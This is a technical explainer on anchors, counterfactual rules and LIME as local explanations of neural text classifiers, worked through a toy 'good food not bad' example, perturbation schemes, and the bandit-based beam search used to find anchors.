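# Anchors and counterfactual rules as local explanations of neural text classifiers

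## What a local rule says about a text classifier's prediction

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose calculations are too large for anyone to follow. A local rule is a short if-then statement that explains one of these labels using the words of the text. An anchor is a set of words from the text whose presence keeps the label the same, with high probability, when the other words change. A counterfactual rule lists changes to the words that should produce a different label.

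People want such rules because accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. For one post, the prediction depended partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. The classifier was relying on a quirk of its training data that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

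### From words to vectors and back to words

Many classifiers return a probability along with the label. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, illustrate this with film reviews. In their example, the classifier gives "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a probability of 0.91 for positive. It gives "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 for negative, the correct label, and so gets that review wrong. An explanation of the second prediction has to account for the wrong label, because it explains the classifier's behaviour rather than the quality of the film.

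A neural network must turn words into numbers before it can process them. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of real numbers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as giving similar vectors to words with similar meanings or contextual roles. The earliest word vectors were readable because each position held a count of how often the word occurred with a particular context word. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) attributes the loss of this readability to later models such as Word2Vec and GloVe, which condensed the counts into far fewer dimensions. *Local Interpretation of Deep Learning Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Lam, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies two restaurant-review classifiers. One uses 300 numbers per word, and the other uses 768 that also depend on the surrounding sentence. A restaurant manager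 could not interpret an individual number, such as a value of 0.4 in the 212th position for "pricey".

The word "unreadable" now needs some qualification. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work that has tied behavioural properties of language models to identifiable structures inside them, and has changed the behaviour by intervening on several of those structures. This work requires access to the model's internals, but the methods behind local rules do not. They avoid the embeddings by describing the text in a second, much cruder way.

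The cruder description is a list with one position per word, holding 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The text "good food not bad" becomes 1111. *bLIMEy* (2019) explains that removing the words whose value has changed to 0 turns such a list back into text, so 1011 stands for "good not bad". Only the explanation uses this list, and the classifier still receives ordinary text and builds its own embeddings from it.

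A local explanation can leave out what the model responded to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin concede that listing which patches of an image are present cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A text classifier that reacted to word order would raise the same difficulty, because a list of the words present doesn't record their order in the text.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

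In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) tested explanation methods on classifiers so simple that the correct explanation is known in advance. One classifier returns "positive" if the word "good" is present, or if "not" and "bad" are both present, and "negative" otherwise. It would misclassify "not good" as positive, but different combinations of words can produce the same label, as is plausibly true of real classifiers.

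The text "good food not bad" has four words. Each can be kept or removed, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 texts, including the original and the empty text.

| What remains of "not bad" | "good" present | "good" absent |
|---|---|---|
| both words | "good food not bad", "good not bad": positive | "food not bad", "not bad": positive |
| only "not" | "good food not", "good not": positive | "food not", "not": negative |
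| only "bad" | "good food bad", "good bad": positive | "food bad", "bad": negative |
| neither word | "good food", "good": positive | "food", the empty text: negative |

Ten of the 16 are positive: all eight that contain "good", and the two that lack it but contain "not" and "bad". The word "food" never changes the prediction.

### The terms, on the toy case

This classifier is a black box to someone who can feed it texts and read off the labels but cannot see the rule inside. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) also use the term for systems whose internals humans can inspect but not interpret, as is usual with neural networks. A local explanation accounts for one output of the black box, here the label "positive" for "good food not bad", whereas a global explanation would have to describe the classifier's behaviour on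 every possible text.

The neighbourhood is the set of altered versions of the text that a method uses to estimate its explanation. In the toy case it can be all 16 texts. Guidotti and colleagues point out that the method has to generate this neighbourhood itself. For a review of 20 different words, deletion alone yields 1,048,576 versions, so in practice methods use a sample. Many methods also replace words, whereas the toy case only deletes them.

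A surrogate is a simple model that someone trains on the neighbourhood, with the black box's labels as the right answers. An example is a decision tree with a single question: is "good" present? If yes, positive; if no, negative. Fidelity is the share of neighbourhood texts on which surrogate and black box give the same label. This little tree is right on 14 of the 16 and wrong on "food not bad" and "not bad", a fidelity of 87.5%. (Guidotti and colleagues report fidelity as an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall. Lam and colleagues use the plain share.)

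The hit rate is the share of explained texts for which the surrogate gives the same label as the black box. If a researcher explains 20 reviews, each with its own surrogate, and the labels match in 19 cases, the hit rate is 95%. The one-question tree scores a hit on "good food not bad" because both it and the classifier return "positive".

The same tree also gives the counterfactual rule that if "good" is absent, the label is negative. Applying this rule to the explained text gives the counterfactual text "food not bad", which the black box still labels positive. This text is not valid, because a valid counterfactual text changes the black box's label, as "food bad" does. A surrogate can therefore have decent fidelity and score a hit on the explained text, yet produce a counterfactual rule that doesn't change the black box's label when applied to that text.

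For counterfactual rules, researchers measure the hit rate on the counterfactual texts. With two labels, this is the same as validity if the rule predicts a change, but with three labels it is not. Lam and colleagues give the example of a positive text for which the rule predicts "neutral" and the black box predicts "negative". The counterfactual text is valid because the label has changed, but it counts as a miss because the two predictions disagree.

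Precision and coverage belong to rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define the precision of a set of words A as the probability that an altered text z gets the same label as the original text x, given that z contains all the words in A:

prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z contains A ),

where f is the black box. A is an anchor if its precision reaches a chosen threshold, which they set at 0.95. Coverage is the probability that an altered text contains A in the first place. If all 16 toy texts are equally likely, the figures are as follows.

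| Words required to stay | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| "food" | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| "not" | 6 of 8 (75%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| "good" | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| "not" and "bad" | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The first row helps in interpreting a precision figure. A rule with no words already has a precision of 62.5% here because most of the neighbourhood is positive, and requiring "food" does not raise it.

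Either "good" alone or "not" together with "bad" is enough for the label. When several sets of words pass the threshold, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin selects the one with the largest coverage, so it reports only "good". Real anchors tend to cover much less. *MAnchors* (2025), a study of how to speed up the search, reports that ordinary anchors for a Llama language model on sentiment analysis had an average coverage of 0.10 and an average length of 4.34 conditions.

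### LIME, the usual baseline

Later studies often compare rules with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME's surrogate is a linear model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words present to get a score. The method repeatedly deletes random words from the text, asks the black box for its output on each version, and fits the weights so that the scores come close to those outputs. Versions nearer the original count for more in the fit. Each has an importance of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast importance falls with distance. A cap on the number of words with non-zero weight keeps the result short. On the toy case, a fit to all 16 texts with equal importance gives "good" a weight of 0.75, "not" and "bad" 0.25 each, and "food" zero. Lopardo and Garreau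 found the same ordering when they ran LIME on the classifier, whereas the anchor method returned only "good". LIME picks up all three words that matter, but its weights don't show that "not" and "bad" work only as a pair. Someone who saw a positive weight on "not" might expect it to help in "food not", which is negative. This was Ribeiro and colleagues' main criticism of LIME in 2018. They called it unclear coverage, meaning that the weights come without any statement of which other texts they apply to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats LIME and anchors as the two ends of one design space, with a local linear model at one end and a local rule at the other.

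### Keeping the label and changing it

An anchor is a claim that the label stays the same as long as certain words stay, while a counterfactual rule is a claim that the label changes if certain words change. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, match the two kinds of explanation to two questions. The answer to "Why was Alice refused a loan?" is that her income is $20,000, and the answer to "Why was she not accepted?" is that she would have been with an income of $35,000. The two explanations generally give different information, though they are equivalent for a classifier that looks for a single word. They are also tested differently. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests whether features are sufficient by holding them fixed and letting the others change, and whether they are necessary by changing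 only those features.

The word "good" passes the first test perfectly and fails the second. All eight texts that keep it are positive. Delete it and nothing else, and "food not bad" remains, which is positive as well. The same goes for every other single deletion: "good not bad", "good food bad" and "good food not" are all positive. An anchor can therefore be flawless while the deletion of its only word has no effect whatsoever, because the text contains a second sufficient set that takes over. Reversing the label takes at least two deletions, either "good" and "not" or "good" and "bad". (Each pair takes one word from each sufficient set, which is an instance of a general duality between the two kinds of claim.)

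The opposite failure occurs with the shorter text "food not bad", which the classifier also labels positive. Deleting "not" leaves "food bad" and flips the label, so the counterfactual claim about "not" is true. But "not" is not an anchor for this text, because keeping it does not guarantee a positive label. Of the four altered versions that keep "not", the classifier labels "food not bad" and "not bad" positive and "food not" and "not" negative, a precision of 50%.

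*Beyond Attribution* (2024) defines the precision of a counterfactual rule as the share of texts satisfying the rule that receive its new label. For "if 'good' is absent, then negative", precision on the 16 texts is 6 of 8, or 75%. But one of the two exceptions is the text that lacks "good" and otherwise matches the original, so the rule fails on the text that matters to someone asking about this review. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) measures the probabilities of sufficiency and necessity. The probability of sufficiency is the share of texts with a given feature that have the label, which is the same as an anchor's precision. The probability of necessity is the share of texts with the label that have the feature. "Good" scores 8 of 8 on sufficiency and 8 of 10 on necessity; "not" with "bad" scores 4 of 4 and 4 of 10. In propositional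 logic, "no label without the feature" and "if the label, then the feature" are equivalent, but Watson and colleagues stress that the corresponding probabilities can differ. For "good" on the 16 texts, they are 75% and 80%, respectively.

A counterfactual claim can also be stronger or weaker, depending on how many texts it must hold for. Amgoud and Cooper call it weakly valid if making the change to the explained case, with everything else held fixed, gives another label. It is strongly valid if no case with the changed features has the original label. Their example is a classifier that chooses where to take a friend. On a mild day, with a friend who likes climbing, it returns "mountain". If the friend had preferred skiing, it would have returned "cinema", so the counterfactual is weakly valid. It is not strongly valid, because the classifier returns "mountain" for a friend who likes skiing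 on a freezing day. Deleting both "good" and "not" from the toy text gives a strongly valid counterfactual, because all four texts that contain neither word are negative.

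## How the altered texts behind a rule are generated

Building a neighbourhood requires choosing what replaces the words that are removed. Ribeiro and colleagues made this choice part of their definition of an anchor, because they measure precision on texts drawn from a "perturbation distribution" D. The same words can therefore have a different precision under a different D, even with the same classifier.

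Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment*, a demonstration of the company's explanation library Alibi, shows how much the choice of D matters by explaining one prediction five times, with a different D each time. The sentence is "a visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification", and the classifier labels it negative. The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per word and classifies about 76% of test reviews correctly. It is much simpler than a neural network, so it is easier to see why the anchors differ.

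### Three ways to fill a gap

The crudest scheme overwrites words with "UNK", short for "unknown". Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, describe how the original anchor software does this by default. The program makes n copies of the text. For each word outside the anchor, it draws a number B from a binomial distribution with n trials and probability 1/2, picks B copies at random and writes "UNK" over the word in those copies. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is the same as flipping a fair coin for every such word in every copy. Any particular set of B copies comes up with probability

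C(n, B)/2ⁿ × 1/C(n, B) = 1/2ⁿ,

where C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B copies out of n. A particular sequence of n coin flips has the same probability. If "flashy" is the anchor, 13 words and the full stop remain, and on average seven of these 14 become "UNK". The two occurrences of "and" get separate coins, whereas LIME removes every occurrence of a word together.

The 2018 paper on anchors describes a different scheme. It replaces a word with another of the same part of speech, and words with more similar embeddings have a higher chance of selection. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the resulting sentences as coherent. Lopardo and colleagues note that the official software doesn't include this option, though Alibi does. Lam and colleagues built their own version for restaurant reviews. For each word, they rank the words in their dataset that share its part of speech by cosine similarity,

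(W₁ · W₂) / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where W₁ and W₂ are the two embeddings. They then draw a replacement from the 50 nearest words, with better odds for nearer ones. Their published procedure has no coin flip, so every word goes through the draw. They also used each classifier's own type of embedding, which means that the same review has different neighbours depending on which classifier they were explaining.

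A third option is a masked language model, a network trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The program hides about half the words outside the anchor and samples replacements from the model's predictions. Filling all the gaps at once, independently of each other, is fast but produces phrases such as "highly an exercise". The program can instead fill them one at a time, so that each prediction takes the earlier replacements into account, but this takes much more computation. According to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*, Alibi uses "UNK" by default, and the default for its language-model option is to sample from the 100 most likely words with equal probability. For the demonstration, Seldon used the 20 most likely words and weighted them by probability.

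The five runs gave five different anchors.

| What replaces a word | One altered text, still negative | Anchor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "UNK" | "a UNK flashy UNK UNK opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style UNK mystification" | "flashy" | 99% |
| One of the 100 most similar words | "the purposely flashy but narratively rosy and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification" | "exercise", "vapid" | 99% |
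| One of the 20 most similar words, weighted by similarity | "a visually flashy but narratively glossy and critically vapid exercise in accentuate and omission" | "exercise", "flashy" | 100% |
| Language model, all gaps at once | "a visually flashy but socially opaque and visually an exercise in style and mystification" | "exercise", "flashy", "opaque" | 95% |
| Language model, one gap at a time | "a fairly flashy but narratively vivid and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification" | "flashy", "exercise", "vapid" | 96% |

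Seldon comments on the first run that "flashy" basically guarantees a negative prediction. The fourth run contains a counterexample: "a very flashy but narratively opaque and highly imaginative exercise" is classified as positive. The two results are compatible because the runs test different texts. The "UNK" scheme can only remove words, so "flashy" appears only with what remains of a negative review. The language model can add words such as "imaginative" or "enjoyable", whose positive weights may outweigh that of "flashy", so the anchor needs more words to keep the prediction negative.

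The anchors also omit some words that every altered text kept. In both language-model runs, Seldon told the program never to alter "and", "a", "but" or "in", which make up five of the sentence's 14 words. Some of the variation between runs may be chance, since the search relies on random samples and the last run used smaller ones. Still, a reader who sees only "flashy, 99%" can't tell which kind of text the 99% refers to.

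The method of generating altered texts also limits the conditions a counterfactual rule can contain. If the neighbourhood contains only texts made by deleting words, the rule can only require that certain words be absent, as in "if 'good' is absent, then negative". A rule such as "if 'imaginative' is present, then positive" requires a neighbourhood in which that word appears.

### Broken text and unchanging labels

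Text full of "UNK" is out-of-distribution, unlike anything in the classifier's training data. This is harmless for some classifiers. Lopardo and colleagues studied classifiers that first convert a text into weighted word counts, and for these, replacing a word with "UNK" has exactly the same effect as deleting it. A neural network that reads the whole sequence has to process the fragments as they stand, and its training did not prepare it to handle them sensibly. A rule based on its outputs may therefore describe how the network treats fragments rather than ordinary text. Lopardo and colleagues acknowledge that such texts can fool a classifier, and report that their findings about which words anchors select held up in experiments where the language model BERT filled the gaps.

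Replacing words with similar ones avoids much of the garbled text. But if every replacement means nearly the same as the original, the label almost never changes, and we learn little about what would change it. If 95% of the altered texts keep the label whatever words they contain, even a rule with no words reaches the usual threshold. Lam and colleagues suspected that the texts in their own neighbourhoods were too alike in this way, with fewer than 1% of them neutral.

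Miron, Frasincar and Truşcǎ (2023), in *Explaining a Deep Learning Model for Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification*, tried to correct label imbalance by filtering. They generated 5,000 versions of each of 25 restaurant-review sentences by similarity sampling, replacing each word with probability 1/2. They labelled all the versions with a neural classifier, then kept 150 per sentence, aiming for 50 negative, 50 neutral and 50 positive. The neutral share rose from 0.3% to 5.9%, which was 221 texts instead of the 1,250 needed for balance. The negative share fell slightly, from 34.2% to 32.5%. Filtering fell short because, for many sentences, the sampler had produced too few texts with the rarer labels.

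The effect on the explanations was small. LIME's fidelity rose from 90.1% to 91.1%, and its hit rate was 100% both times. The two fidelity figures come from different sets of texts, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that balancing helps.

Miron and colleagues learned more by varying the share of words they replaced, from 10% to 100%, while keeping the filter.

| Chance of replacing each word | Neutral texts | Fidelity | Hit rate |
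|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 70% | 7.1% | 92.7% | 100% |
| 80% | 7.2% | 92.5% | 96% |
| 90% | 7.7% | 93.1% | 92% |
| 100% | 7.9% | 93.1% | 88% |

Replacing more words gave more varied labels and a surrogate that matched the classifier better on the neighbourhood. Beyond 70% replacement, the surrogate started to get some of the explained sentences wrong. For the sentence "the owner is belligerent to guests that have a complaint", one version at 50% ended "belligerent to people that make a request", which a customer might write. One version at 100% had the owner "belligerent about drinks which use the disappointment". Miron and colleagues recommend 70%, though the drop from 100% to 88% of explained sentences correct amounts to three misses out of 25. They suggest choosing replacements that fit the context but differ in sentiment, so that labels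 change by design.

Balancing the labels distorts an anchor's precision, a problem that doesn't arise with LIME's weights. Precision is a share of the texts in the neighbourhood, so discarding texts because of their label changes it. In the toy case, "not" has a precision of 6 out of 8, or 75%. Balancing the labels could mean keeping all six negative texts and a random six of the ten positive ones. On average, 3.6 of the positive texts with "not" would remain, alongside both negative ones, and precision would fall to about 64% even though the classifier hadn't changed. An anchor's precision is therefore meaningful only if the texts weren't selected by label, although a decision tree benefits from having enough examples of each label to find the border between them.

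### Working back from texts with the other label

Cai, Zimek and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, start from real texts that the classifier labels differently and move towards the explained text. Their first method, XPROA, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses a text into a vector (here 128 numbers) and the other turns a vector back into text. It works as follows:

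1. Find the 20 real texts with the opposite label whose vectors are nearest to that of the explained text.
2. Pick two of them at random and decode points along the line between their vectors. Keep the points whose texts still have the opposite label.
3. Decode points along the line from each of these to the explained text.
4. Take the nearest texts with the opposite label as new starting points, and repeat until no nearer ones turn up.

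The final neighbourhood contains equal numbers of the nearest texts with each label. For "i love this story", it included "i love this book" and "i hate the story".

The second method, XPROB, doesn't use the autoencoder. It takes 80 real texts with the opposite label and inserts the words of the explained text into them one by one, putting each word where it is most likely to fit with the adjacent words, based on word counts from a corpus. A penalty discourages overwriting long stretches. The results are less fluent ("love very poor story"), but anyone can check how each one was made.

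Generated neighbours can reveal faults in a classifier that deletion would miss, because they can contain words that the original text lacks. While explaining why a neural classifier labelled "the desserts were very bland" negative, XPROA generated "the sausage were very good", which the classifier also labelled negative. Cai and colleagues found that "sausage" was rare in the training data and appeared more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones.

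The methods were compared by editing each text as its explanation suggested and measuring how far the classifier's confidence in the text's original label fell. On restaurant reviews with the neural classifier, the average fall was 0.51 for LIME, 0.83 for XPROA and 0.82 for XPROB. The comparison favours XPROA and XPROB, which could also insert outside words such as "hate", while LIME could only work with the words already there. But xSPELLS, which Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri introduced in *Explaining Sentiment Classification* (2020) and which samples the vector space at random, scored only 0.29 even though it can also use outside words.

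XPROA's results depend heavily on its autoencoder. On Amazon review titles, its average fall was 0.57. When Cai and colleagues switched to another common type of autoencoder with the same structure, the fall dropped to 0.33, about the same as LIME's 0.34. The replacement was poor at reproducing the texts it had compressed, and for "stay the hell away from this book" it generated the neighbour "where s roy with the rest?". XPROB was less sensitive to its corpus, and its results were stable from about 5,000 texts upwards. It was also faster than XPROA, taking 0.8 seconds per explanation compared with 4.6 on the same task, though LIME took only 0.02.

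### Rewrites by a large language model

A large language model can write fluent variants without special training, but a free paraphrase may change the wording, syntax and tone all at once, and then nobody can tell which of them changed the label. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts the language model to filling gaps. A program chooses which words to keep, and the language model must copy those exactly and write something new in the remaining positions. Each pattern of gaps yields one text. Of the 20 texts per explanation, half are "neutral" rewrites, where the model is instructed to preserve the label, and half are "boundary" rewrites, where it is instructed to change it. For the boundary rewrites, the prompt forbids synonyms of important words, because the model otherwise tends to replace "terrible" with "poor" when a word like "great" is needed.

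They tested the method on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the word weights with the words that human annotators had marked as important. The score is the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random order gets 0.5. In the table, SHAP also deletes words, LLiMe uses free paraphrases by a language model, and integrated gradients requires access to the classifier's internals.

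| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammatical acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

In the grammar task, deleting random words can keep the label from changing, because all 50 sentences were already ungrammatical and deletion seldom repairs a sentence. Mihaila and colleagues' own table gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that the quality of the neighbourhood is the main bottleneck for explanations of this kind. SHAP also deletes words, yet it scores 0.544 on grammar, while LIME does far worse than a random order. Something other than deletion must be lowering LIME's score, so the reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME exaggerate what fluent text contributes. The gains over SHAP are between 10%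 and 29%.

The evaluation also measures agreement with people rather than with the classifier. LIME-LLM deliberately masks strong sentiment words to try to change the label, and the language model has learned which words tend to make a sentence positive. Both could bring the weights closer to human judgement even where the classifier relies on an odd word like "sausage".

Mihaila and colleagues measured word weights and did not produce rules. Their texts would suit a local decision tree, which needs examples of both labels, although 20 texts are few for growing one. They would not suit an anchor search, because the boundary rewrites are meant to change the label and would lower the precision of every candidate anchor. Using the neutral rewrites, which are meant to preserve the label, would push every candidate's precision towards 100%.

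## How an anchor is searched for

Once someone has chosen how to alter a text, every set of its words has a definite precision and coverage, and finding an anchor becomes a search through those sets. Ribeiro and colleagues state the problem in one line:

maximise cov(A) subject to P( prec(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A is a set of words from the text, τ is the precision threshold, and δ is the risk of error that the user accepts.

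The condition involves a probability because computing the exact precision for an arbitrary black box would mean labelling every altered text that contains A. A program can only sample these texts and count how many keep the label. The probability comes from this sampling, since the precision is fixed. With δ = 0.05, at most one run in 20 should return a set whose true precision is below τ.

### Too many sets to check

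A 20-word text has just over a million sets of words, one for each version that deletion can produce. Testing each set on 100 altered texts would take more than 100 million calls to the black box for a single explanation, and each additional word doubles that number.

There is no general shortcut either. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues studied functions with d yes-or-no inputs, where each input that isn't held fixed is equally likely to be yes or no. This matches the toy text if a program deletes each word with probability 1/2. They asked whether holding some set of at most k inputs fixed preserves the output with a given probability. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) notes that other authors call this probability "precision", so the question is whether a short enough anchor exists.

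Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which they describe as "beyond the scope of conventional computing". The problem is hard because there are too many sets to check and because computing the exact precision of even one set is hard. Sampling can mostly handle the second difficulty, except for sets whose precision is almost exactly at the threshold, but it doesn't reduce the number of sets. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, for any α > 0. Even that guarantee would be very weak, since returning the whole text is always within a factor of d. According to Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, the same limit applies to decision trees, so a simpler classifier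 doesn't necessarily make the search easier.

These are results about the worst case. A search without any such guarantee may still do well on ordinary reviews.

### Adding one word at a time

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had already built a simpler search, which they named aLIME. It looked for the shortest rule with high enough precision, adding whichever condition raised the precision most until the rule passed. The 2018 algorithm extends this idea:

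1. Start from the empty rule, which applies to every altered text.
2. Make new candidates by adding one word of the text to each rule kept so far.
3. Drop any candidate whose coverage is no larger than that of the best anchor found so far. If none remain, stop and return that anchor.
4. Sample altered texts to find the B candidates with the highest precision, and keep only those.
5. Sample further until it is clear which of these reach τ. If one of them has a larger coverage than the best anchor so far, it becomes the new best. Go back to step 2.

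The search always ends, because the complete text is an anchor with a precision of 1. With B = 1, the search greedily follows a single rule and can't undo a bad choice. With a larger B, it is a beam search, which follows several rules at once.

A made-up classifier shows the difference between greedy and beam search. Suppose it returns "positive" if "not" and "bad" are both present, or if "very" is present with at least two of "fresh", "warm", "crisp" and "sweet". The text is "not bad very fresh warm crisp sweet", and the program deletes each word with probability 1/2. In the first round, "very" has a precision of 0.77, "not" and "bad" have 0.67 each, and the other four words have 0.58 each. A greedy search with exact precisions keeps "very". Adding "fresh" raises the precision to 0.91, and adding a third word, such as "warm", raises it to 1. This three-word anchor has a coverage of 1/8.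 But "not" and "bad" together also have a precision of 1, with a coverage of 1/4. A beam search with B = 2 finds this pair in the second round, because it keeps one of the two words along with "very" after the first.

Beam search also takes far less computation than checking every set. For a text of 20 words and B = 10, it examines at most 20 + 190 + 180 + 170 = 560 candidates to find rules of up to four words.

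### Deciding where to sample

Sampling every candidate equally would waste calls to the black box on words that are obviously poor. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice in step 4 as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate is one arm. To pull an arm, the program draws an altered text that contains the candidate's words and runs the black box on it. The reward is 1 if the label matches the original and 0 if it doesn't, so the arm's average reward is the candidate's precision. The program's goal is to find the best arms with as few pulls as possible, rather than to maximize its total reward along the way.

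The search chooses the B best candidates with KL-LUCB, an algorithm from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan's *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection* (2013). The algorithm gives every candidate a lower and an upper confidence bound and splits the candidates into the B with the highest averages and the rest. It then draws more samples for the two candidates most likely to be in the wrong group, which are the one in the top group with the lowest lower bound and the one outside it with the highest upper bound. Sampling stops when the upper bound of the candidate outside the top group exceeds the lower bound of the one inside it by no more than a tolerance ε.

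The letters KL stand for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the label stayed the same in a share p of a candidate's n samples, the candidate's bounds are the lowest and highest values of q for which n × KL(p, q) is at most β. The number β grows slowly with the number of candidates and rounds, and is larger for a smaller δ.

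Suppose that on the toy text "good food not bad", the label stayed positive in all 100 samples that kept "good" and in 75 of 100 that kept "not". The formula for β in Seldon's Alibi gives about 12.7 for four candidates in the first round at δ = 0.05. The KL lower bound for "good" is then 0.88 and the KL upper bound for "not" is 0.92. They differ by 0.04, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, so the program can stop comparing the two words. aLIME used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives bounds of p ± √(β/2n). With the same β, these would be 0.75 for "good" and 1 for "not", and the program would need roughly 200 samples of each word to get within the tolerance. KL bounds are much tighter when a precision is close to 1, as an anchor's has to be.

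Choosing samples adaptively saves a moderate number of model calls. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) used LUCB in a similar beam search to find sets of causes, and reports 11% to 37% fewer calls than with simple averaging in nearly all settings.

Step 5 needs its own samples because "good" can be the best candidate without having a precision above 0.95. At δ = 0.05, a rule that never fails must keep the label 59 times in a row before its lower bound passes 0.95, because a rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 would keep the label 58 times in a row slightly more than 5% of the time. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so Alibi requires a longer unbroken run for larger beams. For a text of 20 words and B = 10, the run must be 160 samples long.

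### The search on "good food not bad"

If the program deletes each free word with probability 1/2, all 16 versions of the toy text are equally likely. The precisions are then the same as those counted earlier, which were 0.625 for the empty rule, 0.75 for "not", 1 for "good", and 1 for "not" with "bad".

The empty rule fails the threshold, so the search moves on to single words. There are four, and with B = 10 it keeps them all. "Good" passes and becomes the best anchor, with a coverage of 1/2. Every pair of words has a coverage of 1/4, so step 3 drops them all and the search ends. It never tests "not" with "bad", so it doesn't report the second sufficient set.

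### What the settings trade

Ribeiro and colleagues used the same four settings throughout their 2018 paper and left studying their effect to later work. Alibi's defaults for text, listed in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text*, differ in three of the four.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ, precision threshold | 0.95 | 0.95 | fewer exceptions, but longer rules and more sampling |
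| δ, risk of error | 0.05 | 0.1 | less sampling, but more rules that fall short of τ |
| ε, tolerance between candidates | 0.1 | 0.15 | less sampling, but a weaker candidate may survive |
| B, width of the beam | 10 | 1 | fewer missed anchors, but more sampling |

(The names are a trap for anyone who moves between the two. Alibi's argument "tau" is the paper's ε, and the paper's τ is called "threshold".)

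The threshold τ has the most direct effect on what a reader sees. At τ = 1, an anchor would have to hold without exception, a condition logicians call a sufficient reason. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) presents probabilistic versions, such as anchors, as a response to the complaint that this condition is too strict. Koriche and colleagues use an invented loan application to show how relaxing it shortens an explanation. An exact explanation of the approval needs six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. If the explanation used only income and debt ratio, 2% of matching applicants would receive a different decision. They also consider the reverse problem, in which the user fixes the number of conditions and the search minimizes the error.

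The tolerance ε can change the path of the search. In the example with "very", the first-round precisions of "very" and "not" differ by 0.094, so with ε = 0.1 the program may stop sampling before it knows which is better. A greedy search might then pick "not" and find the shorter anchor by luck. If ε is very small, two nearly equal candidates can require very many samples. For such cases, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a higher ε or δ, or a cap on the number of samples.

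How long this sampling takes depends mainly on the speed of the black box. In 2018, each explanation took between a few seconds and a few minutes. *MAnchors* reports an average of 32 seconds for a random forest on sentiment analysis and 513 seconds for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. To shorten the search, its program stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8 for each text it explains. When a similar text arrives, the program replaces each word of the stored rule with the most similar word in the new text, such as "best" with "nice", and continues the search from there. This cut the average for Llama to 59 seconds and the number of samples by 87%, but the anchors grew by about one word, to an average of 5.39 words. Both searches ran with δ = 0.6, so the precision condition had to hold with a probability of only 40%. Both would presumably take longer at the 2018 setting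 of 0.05.

### Shortest instead of widest

The software that most people run solves a slightly different problem from the one in the paper. Lopardo and colleagues found that the official program, by default, looks for the shortest set that reaches the threshold instead of the one with the largest coverage. They explain that coverage can take a lot of computation and that users often have no collection of texts to measure it on. Alibi's defaults have much the same effect because they make the search greedy and stop it at the first anchor that reaches the threshold. In the example with "very", the search would usually return three words when two would be enough.

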